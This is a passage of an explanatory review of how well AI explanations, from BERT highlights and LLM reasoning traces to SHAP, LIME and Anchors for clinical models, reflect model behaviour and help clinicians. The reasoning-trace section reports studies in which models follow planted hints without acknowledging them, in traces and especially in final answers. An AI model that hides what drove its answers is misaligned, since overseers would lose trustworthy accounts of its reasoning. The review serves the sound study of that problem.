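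*Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, examined whether people prefer simpler highlights, with simplicity measured by entropy. Three annotators compared pairs of highlights produced from 24 BERT models. They largely agreed on which highlight emphasised fewer words, but agreed much less on which one emphasised the right words or made sense. The correlation between judging a highlight simpler and judging it more sensible was only 0.27. The researchers call this a moderate preference for simplicity, but the correlation is weak and comes from only three people.

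Simpler highlights also tended to match the words that people marked as reasons for labelling a post as hate speech. The average correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on how the researchers combined the annotators' markings. Random baselines averaged 0.10 to 0.30, so some of the match comes just from concentrating the scores on a few words. The abstract of the same paper, *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, therefore warns that simpler explanations need not match human reasons.

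On all four datasets, the best-performing model gave more complex highlights than the worst-performing one, so a developer who chose a model for its short highlights could end up with a less accurate model. Short highlights were also not a reliable sign of an easy case, because highlights were hardly any more complex for sentences on which human annotators disagreed about the correct label.

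## Text: explanations written by language models

Highlights can only mark words already in the text. A language model can write that it treats "not bad" as mild praise, which separate word scores cannot express. But nothing ensures that such an explanation matches how the model reached its rating, and poor explanations can still persuade readers, as with the chest X-rays.

### Trace, summary or explanation

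The reader may see a language model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes after the answer. Suppose a user supplies a town history, asks who was mayor while a bridge was being built, and adds that it was probably Brown. The three texts might look like this:

| Shown to the reader | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Construction ran from 1931 to 1934. Adams was mayor until 1932, so he fits. The user thinks it was Brown, who took over in 1932, so he fits too. Wait, does the question mean the whole period? Neither covers it. Brown is probably what they want." |
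| Summary | "Compared both mayors' terms with the construction dates and chose Brown, who was in office for most of the work." |
| Explanation after the answer | "Brown became mayor in 1932, while the bridge was under construction." |

The summary leaves out the user's suggestion and the doubt about the question, and it adds a reason, "for most of the work", that isn't in the trace. Everything in the explanation is true, but it also leaves out Adams, so the reader can't tell that there was a second candidate.

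According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries of a model's reasoning that some companies display are about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and they can make a check look like a derivation, or an uncertain recollection look like a definite value.

### Which version people find clearest

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared these kinds of text using traces from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. The questions were about events that overlap in time, like the mayor and the bridge. Four groups of 25 people each saw five questions, with the answers and one kind of text:

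- R1's full trace
- a summary of it in under 100 words
- an explanation written after the answer
- a "verified" trace, which an algorithm built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the summaries and the explanations from R1's traces, so the explanations were one model's account of another model's answer.

| Average rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Verified trace |
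|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings could not be 3.46, so they are probably means. People rated the full traces as the hardest to follow and the most tiring. The researchers tested for significance only between R1's traces and the verified ones, so the smaller differences between the other texts may be due to chance. People reported more effort with the verified traces (2.86) than with summaries (2.39) or explanations (2.17), so the verified traces were not the easiest on every measure.

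The study counts "no major gaps" and "consistent with the passage" as faithfulness, but these ratings measure how plausible a text is, not whether it matches what R1 did. The verified traces also got the highest rating, 4.86, for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had written them and they contained none of the model's reasoning.

Before collecting these ratings, the researchers had trained four small language models on the same kinds of text. R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four, while the verified traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. So the text that people found hardest to read was usually the most useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for readers. That would make explanations easier to read,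 but readers would no longer see the text the model produced before its answer. The study doesn't show that these separate explanations are faithful, or that they help anyone notice a wrong answer.

### What traces leave out

Even the full trace can be unfaithful, because a model has access to both the prompt and the trace when it writes its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer. If the model also takes information directly from the prompt, that information can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. In the bridge example, the model could choose Brown because of the user's remark even though its trace discusses only dates.

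Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint that points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the trace mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and it also depended on the hint:

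| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

Young found a rate of 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader, or the model had changed in the meantime, so the higher overall rate doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

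The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the criterion. Young's main figures come from a language model that classified traces by whether they depended on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases first and used other models to classify the remaining cases. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as if it followed from the subject matter alone. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a reader would still be misled about what decided the answer.

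Longer traces were not consistently more complete. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9% of hints, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had a median of 3,818 tokens and acknowledged 56.9%.

People who see only the final answer miss much more. In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so there was little need to discuss hints in the answer.

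### Which steps change the answer

A reader with a complete trace still has to work out which parts of it mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 university graduates and traces for simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the original sentence had depended on the deleted one. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the one that the later sentence depended on.

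They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, it was correct only about 40% of the time.

In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started with what it needed to find instead. Deleting a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance, changed nothing, perhaps because the model could take the distance from the problem itself.

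That change may have affected only the order of the trace, since the models solved all of these problems correctly. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting which sentence leads to which, but not that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the answer itself. They cut a trace off at each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to this probability:

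importance = *P*(same answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(same answer, continuing before it)

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two steps that look like routine self-checks. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, did not change the probability of the final answer. The second, about whether point A was misplaced, exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

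Such steps were rare. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps qualified. But a calculation can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance. If the model would reliably do the calculation anyway, it reaches the same answer whether it continues from just before the step or just after it.

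Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. Ready-made judges did poorly. The best one, with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the random error in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer:

| Trace ended in | Top-ranked 0.5% of steps that were consequential | Best achievable |
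|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| A correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

One reason may be that the consequential step in a wrong response was often the last one, where the model stated an answer that the earlier steps had not led to. Such a step is easy to spot. The judges mostly missed the consequential steps in correct responses, which are more interesting because they show where the model found the solution.

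No people took part, so the study doesn't show how well a mathematician would do. It also concentrated on small models and maths problems. But it gives a reason to doubt trace reviews that rely on a language model to identify the decisive steps.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, came to a more favourable conclusion by testing whether explanations help predict a model's other answers. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model then predicted the first model's decision about another patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

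score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations. Most of the cases came from tables of patients, employees or bank customers, which the researchers turned into sentences.

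A plausible explanation might help even if it has no special connection to the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. These scored between 28% and 33%, while the models' own explanations scored between 30% and 36%. The difference was significant in all five model families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But another model's explanation provided most of the benefit, perhaps because capable models weigh age or cholesterol in similar ways. The 2 to 4 point difference is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain.

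Some explanations were highly misleading: all five predictor models got the next case wrong after reading them. The rate was 6% to 9% for most of the models reported and 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Scores averaged 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

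These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because an explanation can describe a model's criteria correctly without influencing the answer. Suppose a model is already certain to predict heart disease before it writes "The patient's age and chest pain point to heart disease." The sentence has no importance by Du and colleagues' measure, because the answer would be the same without it. But if the model relies on age and chest pain, the sentence will help someone predict its answer for a younger patient. Conversely, finding the sign error at point A corrected one answer but barely helps anyone predict how the model will handle the next geometry problem.

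A hospital that wants a general idea of which features affect a model's decisions can learn something from the model's explanations. An auditor who needs to know whether gender affected a particular decision can't rely on them, because the average gain includes cases like the moral dilemma, where the explanation left out the effect of gender. How much people would gain is also uncertain, because the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiments were language models.

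### Length, repetition and missing steps

The R1 ratings suggest that shorter texts are easier to read, but a short trace may omit steps that the reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured both problems in 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They used four main measures:

- **Length** is the number of tokens or sentences.
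- **Redundancy** is the share of sentences that closely resemble an earlier one, according to a program that compares their meanings.
- **Backtracking** is the number of steps at which the model reverses or abandons its approach, as judged by another language model.
- **Transfer utility** is how well a weaker model can finish the problem from part of the trace. The weaker model gets the first few per cent of the trace, then a little more, and so on up to the whole. The score is its average accuracy over all these lengths.

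The first three measures favour brevity. A trace consisting only of "The answer is 5" would do very well on them without explaining anything, so the researchers added the fourth. The table shows how four of the 12 models rank on each measure. Rank 1 goes to the model whose traces are the shortest, least redundant, least prone to backtracking or most useful to a weaker model.

| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Transfer utility |
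|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and least repetitive model, but its traces did little to help weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that concise traces skip steps that weaker models need, though strong ones don't. None of the 12 models ranked in the top three on every measure.

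On maths problems, weak models also raised fewer false alarms when they checked traces from models with higher transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, this relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because checking those answers takes factual knowledge that the weak models lacked.

The weaker models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and may not resemble human readers. Unlike a language model, a person may get bored by repeated steps and stop reading, or may be able to supply a missing step from experience. Good scores for long traces are therefore consistent with people finding R1's traces exhausting.

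### Training for faithfulness and readability

Developers can try to improve traces instead of choosing between long and short ones. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained a "speaker" model to write traces that other models could continue. The method, called REMUL, works as follows:

1. The speaker writes a trace and an answer.
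2. A program cuts the trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer.
4. The speaker gets a reward for each listener that reaches the same answer, right or wrong.
5. A separate round of training teaches the speaker to give correct answers, without directly training the text of the trace.

The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems for one speaker, Qwen3-14B. "Hint cited" is how often the model cited a hint that had changed its answer. GPT-OSS 20B, another language model, scored readability.

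| Training | Correct answers | Hint cited | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Faithfulness only (steps 1–4) | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| One reward for both | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Faithfulness and readability improved when the speaker learned only from its listeners, but accuracy fell. Training only for accuracy raised accuracy but lowered faithfulness and readability. Combining both goals in a single reward led to lower accuracy and fewer cited hints than no training. REMUL, which trained for the two goals in separate rounds, improved average faithfulness, readability and accuracy, though by less than training for a single goal did.

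After REMUL, the speaker needed slightly more of its trace, on average, before it could answer correctly, so it doesn't seem to have gotten the listeners to agree by stating its answer in the first few lines. Its answers also changed more often when the researchers inserted mistakes into the trace, which suggests that it relied on the trace more.

Rewarding the speaker directly for citing hints was less successful. It raised the citation rate to 78%, but accuracy fell to 46%, and the model relied less on its trace in both of the other tests. A developer who trained a model this way and checked only whether it cited hints would conclude that its traces had become much more faithful.

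REMUL changed the style of the traces only modestly. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which often signal backtracking, fell from an average of 4.2 to 3.8 per trace. Traces became up to 8% shorter on three sets of problems and nearly 3% longer on the fourth. Readability, as scored by a language model, rose by less than one point. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test whether the new traces were easier for people to follow, or helped them predict the model or catch its errors.

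## Patient records: how many features, rules or points to show

A table of patient measurements is already divided into named items, such as "blood pressure" and "cholesterol", whereas someone has to decide how to divide a photograph into regions or a sentence into phrases. This makes it easy to count the items in an explanation and to show fewer of them, but it is much harder to know which ones a doctor can do without.

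### One patient, six explanations

The table shows what a doctor might see with six methods for the earlier patient, who has a 31% risk of heart disease. In this example, the hospital calls any risk of 20% or more "high". The first four methods explain the hospital's existing model. The last two are separate models that would replace it, so their estimates differ.

| Method | What the doctor sees |
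|---|---|
| SHAP | Blood pressure +9 points, cholesterol +6, never smoked −4, and 37 smaller scores. Added to the reference risk of 18%, they give 31%. |
| LIME | A ten-feature formula, led by blood pressure and cholesterol, that gives 27% |
| Anchors | If blood pressure is above 160 and cholesterol is high, the model predicts high risk 90% of the time. |
| Counterfactual | With a blood pressure of 135 in place of 165, the risk would be 19%, which is not high. |
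| Additive model | Forty curves, one per measurement. Their heights at this patient's values add up to a total that corresponds to 28%. |
| Point score | Blood pressure above 160: 2 points. High cholesterol: 1 point. A total of 3 points corresponds to 25%. |

The SHAP scores account for the whole prediction but, as in the earlier numerical example, they hide any interaction between findings.

Correlated measurements can distort the ranking. Suppose the table had separate columns for the upper and lower blood pressure readings, and the model relied on both equally. The 9 points for blood pressure might then split into 4.5 each, and cholesterol, with 6, would move to the top of the list. A doctor who saw only the first item would think cholesterol mattered most, although the two blood pressure readings together contributed more. Showing them as one item would make the list shorter and less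 misleading.

LIME has the same problems, and its formula can also give a different output from the model's, here by 4 percentage points. LIME fits the formula to altered patient records, some of which may describe people who could not exist.

Anchors starts from the patient's values and looks for a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. The rule in the table is easy to apply, but in the earlier example it covered only 80 of 1,000 patients. It also leaves out any factor that moved the estimate in the opposite direction. Never having smoked lowered this patient's estimate by 4 points, but smoking isn't in the rule because the two conditions are enough without it.

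A counterfactual may require an impossible change, such as being ten years younger. Even when the change is possible and the counterfactual describes the model correctly, it can be bad medical advice. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a model that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. The patient would no longer count as high-risk with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. It makes sense for the model to treat oxygen as a warning sign, because patients who need a lot of it tend to be sicker. But turning the oxygen down would not make the patient any safer, and advising it would be dangerous.

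An additive model or a point score is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. A point score simplifies the curves of an additive model into a few steps, so blood pressures of 161 and 200 might both get 2 points. Readers can still misunderstand correlated measurements. For example, the curve for diastolic pressure may be nearly flat only because systolic pressure already gives the model the same information. But the main risk of a simpler model is that its predictions may be worse.

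### How much accuracy a readable model costs

In two user experiments, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues found that the trade-off between models' accuracy and how explainable people found them was much less gradual than the smooth curve textbooks often show, from readable but weak models to opaque but accurate ones (*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, 2022). The trade-off also varied with the situation, for example with the complexity of the data.

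More recent results from patient records also don't show that readable models lose a fixed amount of accuracy. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on four public healthcare datasets. One was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees and was far too large to read. Another was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of measurements. The table shows how often each was right. The numbers of test cases are estimates that assume the researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, which fits the reported accuracies.

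| Dataset | Test cases | Random forest | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean births | about 7,900 | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 346 | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Breast cancer | 171 | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Early-stage diabetes | 156 | 99.4% | 97.4% |

The additive model did better on two datasets and worse on two. On the three smaller datasets, the differences were only four, one and three patients, so they could easily be due to chance. The difference on caesarean births is too large to be due to chance, since the additive model made about three times as many errors there, or roughly 240 more. The researchers used the software's default settings for all the models, so tuning might narrow or widen the gap.

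This additive model was readable in principle, but it wasn't short. For a given patient, about 8 terms had more than a tenth of the strongest term's influence in the caesarean dataset, and 20 to 28 did in the other three datasets. With a cut-off of one hundredth, the count was 31 to 56. This is more than the number of columns in each dataset, because pairs of measurements count as separate terms. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a score that a doctor could add up on paper would be.

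*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares models that use all of a dataset's features with models that use only five. A random forest that predicted whether someone smokes from body measurements and blood tests had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers) of about 83% with all 24 features and about 75.5% with five. On a second dataset, about customers leaving a telephone company, balanced accuracy was 73% with all 19 features and 75% with five.

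The researchers tested the full models with mostly default settings on 50 random splits of the data, but the five-feature models with tuned settings on one split. Tuning should have helped the five-feature models, so their loss of more than 7 points on the medical data is probably real. The telephone data show that such a loss is not inevitable.

### Fidelity and length on four datasets

Qureshi and colleagues also compared explanations of the random forest on the same four datasets. The table compares LIME with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that works directly on the structure of decision trees. A feature counts towards an explanation's length if its score is more than a tenth of the largest score for that patient.

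| | Caesarean births | Eye disease | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: average gap from the forest's probability | 11 points | 17 points | 12 points | 21 points |
| LIME: same yes/no answer as the forest | 93% | 54% | 98% | 92% |
| LIME: number of features | 1.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| SHAP: number of features | 3.9 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| Agreement between their top-five rankings | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

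TreeSHAP had no gap from the forest's probability on any dataset, but this was guaranteed because SHAP scores always add up to the model's output, whether or not each score is right. The result also applies only to the full list of features. For breast cancer, a chart of the top five would leave out about nine others that passed the cut-off.

LIME did worst on eye disease, where its formula gave the same answer as the forest for only 54% of patients, little better than chance. The forest was right only 68% of the time on this dataset and was probably unsure about many patients, so a 17-point error could easily change the answer.

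LIME's explanations were shorter than SHAP's on three datasets but longer on early-stage diabetes. Much of the difference probably comes from LIME's limit of ten features, as in the study of text detectors. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to one hundredth of the largest score, LIME used exactly ten features for every patient on all four datasets, while SHAP used between 15 and 25 on average.

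The last row of the table gives the correlation between LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Both methods explained the same forest's predictions for the same patients, but on eye disease and breast cancer they hardly agreed on the order of the main features. A hospital's choice of method for its display would therefore affect which reasons its doctors see.

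Anchors lets the user set a minimum precision. The next table shows what happened when the researchers raised it from 90% to 99%.

| Dataset | Precision achieved | Patients covered | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean births | 96% → 99% | 29% → 19% | 2.4 → 3.7 |
| Eye disease | 91% → 96% | 2% → 1% | 11.0 → 16.9 |
| Breast cancer | 99% → 100% | 22% → 18% | 2.0 → 2.4 |
| Early diabetes | 93% → 100% | 36% → 19% | 2.1 → 3.6 |

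Stricter rules were longer and covered fewer patients on every dataset. These changes were moderate for breast cancer, where rules with about two conditions were already 99% precise. For eye disease, the rules averaged 17 conditions in a dataset with 19 columns. A rule that long nearly copies the patient's record, and the rules still fell short of the target.

Short rules can also be unstable. The researchers added a small amount of random noise to each patient's values and ran Anchors again. For breast cancer, the old and new rules shared few features, with an average dissimilarity of about 0.7 (0 means the same features and 1 means none in common). Two nearly identical patients could therefore get quite different reasons for the same prediction. However, the noise was not restricted to medically possible values, and some of the change may come from random sampling in Anchors itself.

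A short explanation is also of little use if the model predicts poorly. TabNet, a neural network that selects features for each patient, used about six features for breast cancer, fewer than LIME, SHAP or the additive model. But its predictions were correct for only 43% of patients, which is worse than guessing.

### What nurses and physicians preferred

The dataset comparison involved no readers, but Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems to assess explanations of a neural network for hospital wards. The network was trained on 284,302 admissions and uses 55 features, recorded repeatedly during a patient's stay, to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

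Each participant reviewed five realistic but synthetic patients, all at high risk, and saw three explanations of each prediction in random order. On average, the Integrated Gradients attributions showed 5.6 features, the counterfactuals changed 3.8 features, and the Anchors rules had 3.8 conditions. Participants rated each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five features they considered most important and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

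| Average for each case | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attributions did significantly better than both alternatives on every row, but the advantage in ratings was only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the only difference that was still significant was that they felt attributions had influenced them more. Attributions and rules then scored almost the same on understanding the explanation, at 0.85 and 0.82.

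Each attribution chart showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any other feature that appeared in that patient's counterfactual or rule. The attribution therefore included every feature in the other two explanations, and participants may have preferred it partly because it was more complete.

Thirty of the 39 participants preferred to see only the top few features with their scores, rather than all the features. For rules, 32 of 38 preferred a short list of the main conditions to the full rule. But 18 of the 39 also wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Many clinicians apparently want each explanation to be brief but do not mind having several.

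Almost all of these results are ratings or preferences. The changes in ranking are observed behaviour, but they show that an explanation influenced people, not that people understood the model. Participants never had to predict the model's output or spot a false alarm. With the chest X-rays, doctors preferred the explanations that most often led them to accept wrong advice, so these preferences are a poor guide to safety.

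### A point score against AI advice

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) did measure decisions. Its 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each judged four cases with the Modified Centor Score, a standard point score based on age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and pus on the tonsils. They then judged four others with advice from an AI system that appeared to read photographs of the throat.

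Participants saw the AI's advice with one of three additions: figures on the system's accuracy, a bar chart of the contributions of four visible signs (such as redness), or a set of similar and contrasting cases.

| | Point score | AI + accuracy figures | AI + feature bars | AI + examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
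| Understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Unneeded tests recommended | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians rated the point score highest for understanding and trust, but it led to the fewest correct diagnoses of strep throat. For patients who had strep throat, the display gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, so even a clinician who understood it perfectly would have answered "no", whereas the AI gave a direct "positive" or "negative". The result therefore doesn't show that readable scores produce bad decisions. The score is usually used to help decide who needs a test, and clinicians recommended the fewest unneeded tests when they used it.

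The feature bars did not measurably improve diagnosis. Clinicians who saw them identified about as many strep cases as those who saw only accuracy figures, which don't explain individual predictions. Examples were the only addition that significantly improved how well clinicians identified other cases, compared with the point score.

The AI was a mock-up whose advice was always correct, so clinicians who followed it without thinking got every case right. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the explanations would cause over-reliance. All the clinicians also used the point score first and the AI second, on different patients, and each set of patients included only two cases of strep throat.

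### Agreeing with wrong predictions

There was already some evidence of over-reliance with tables. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found only three studies of clinicians' trust in explanations for tabular data. In one, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 medical practitioners recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners were more likely to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong ones. They also skipped long or repetitive explanations.

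A 2025 study included many more wrong predictions than doctors would normally see. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians real records of COVID-19 patients and predictions of whether each patient needed to go into hospital. Each clinician judged ten patients, five with correct predictions followed by five with wrong ones. They didn't know which were which. For every patient they saw three explanations:

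- SHAP scores for an opaque model
- a small decision tree that imitated this model on similar patients, from a method called AraucanaXAI
- a Bayesian network, which is a separate model that links findings by probabilities and serves as its own explanation

On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they also accepted at least 36 (72%) of the 50 wrong ones. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and one spent longer looking at the records of patients with wrong predictions. Each still agreed with nine of their ten predictions.

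We can't tell from the study whether the explanations caused this, because nobody judged the patients without them. Seeing five correct predictions first may also have encouraged the clinicians to trust the rest. Predictions counted as "wrong" if they differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Some of those decisions could have gone either way, and agreeing with the model in such cases is less worrying than missing an obvious mistake.

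SHAP was the most popular explanation, and the two clinicians who thought aloud read it in 17 seconds on average, compared with more than 30 for the decision tree. Specialists in infectious diseases chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation for 72% of patients. Emergency doctors chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the flowcharts he already followed in his head. The Bayesian network got the lowest ratings for being understandable and for helping with decisions, although it was the only one of the three that needed no separate explanation method. A perfectly faithful explanation can still be hard to read, and Bergomi and colleagues suggest better design and more training might have helped.

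### Choosing features that people understand

Most ways to simplify an explanation reduce the number of features. Rossberg and colleagues instead kept the number at five and chose features that people were more likely to understand. They first asked members of the public to rate how well they understood each feature in the smoking and telephone datasets, and collected about 30 ratings per feature.

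They then trained two random forests on each dataset. One used the five most informative features. For the other, the researchers took the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. On the smoking data, the two sets were:

| Selection | Features | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative | GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | 75.4% |
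| Informative and understandable | Age, weight, height, gender, haemoglobin | 75.5% |

Replacing two laboratory tests with age and weight had almost no effect on accuracy because several features carried similar information. A similar replacement might reduce accuracy more in a dataset where the only predictor of the outcome is an unfamiliar test.

The researchers turned SHAP scores into sentences listing the features for and against each prediction, and tested these on members of the public in September 2026. When 60 people compared the two versions side by side, they said they understood the version with familiar features better in 200 of 300 choices on the smoking data and 185 of 300 on the telephone data. Another 59 people rated each explanation on a scale from 10 to 50 points. The two versions' average ratings differed by only 0.08 points on the smoking data and 1.03 on the telephone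 data, and neither difference was significant.

Rossberg and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison is more sensitive than their rating scale, which they adapted from earlier work and which has not yet been validated. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the benefit is too small for someone who sees only one version to notice. The study did not test whether people who read about age and weight could predict the model's output better than people who read about GTP and creatinine. The choice of features also depends on the audience. A liver specialist already knows what GTP measures, so a hospital would need ratings from its own doctors or patients.

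This approach has an advantage over a top-five list for a large model because the new model has only five inputs, so the explanation can name them all. Any important information missing from the explanation is also missing from the model, and the omission should show up as lower accuracy in testing.

### When the missing feature matters

A short list for a large model lacks that safeguard, because the model may predict correctly while the list leaves out the reason. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses a real example in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient's vital signs would soon set off a hospital alarm. Two explanation methods each listed three main factors. The first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method's list left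 it out.

The clinicians were not very concerned about such differences as long as the alert was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. That is reasonable if they have time for a full examination, but a nurse who has to decide what to check first could lose time by starting with the second list. All the alerts in the examples were correct, so the study doesn't show whether a list with missing factors would make a false alarm harder to recognise.

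Readers usually cannot tell what an explanation leaves out. In the study by Brown and colleagues, even the table of patient data showed only 13 of the model's 55 features, the ones that appeared in at least one of the explanations, so participants could not have objected to the omission of any of the other 42. Their preference for short lists shows how much they wanted to read, but not whether they would have accepted the omissions if they had known about them.

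Showing only the features with the largest scores can also leave out those a doctor can act on. Suppose another patient's largest scores are for age (+7), a previous heart attack (+6), family history (+5) and blood pressure (+4). A three-item list would be accurate, but it would omit blood pressure, the only one of the four that treatment can change. In the interviews by Rahman and colleagues, ten of the 14 clinicians asked for information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine facts such as how long the patient had been in hospital.

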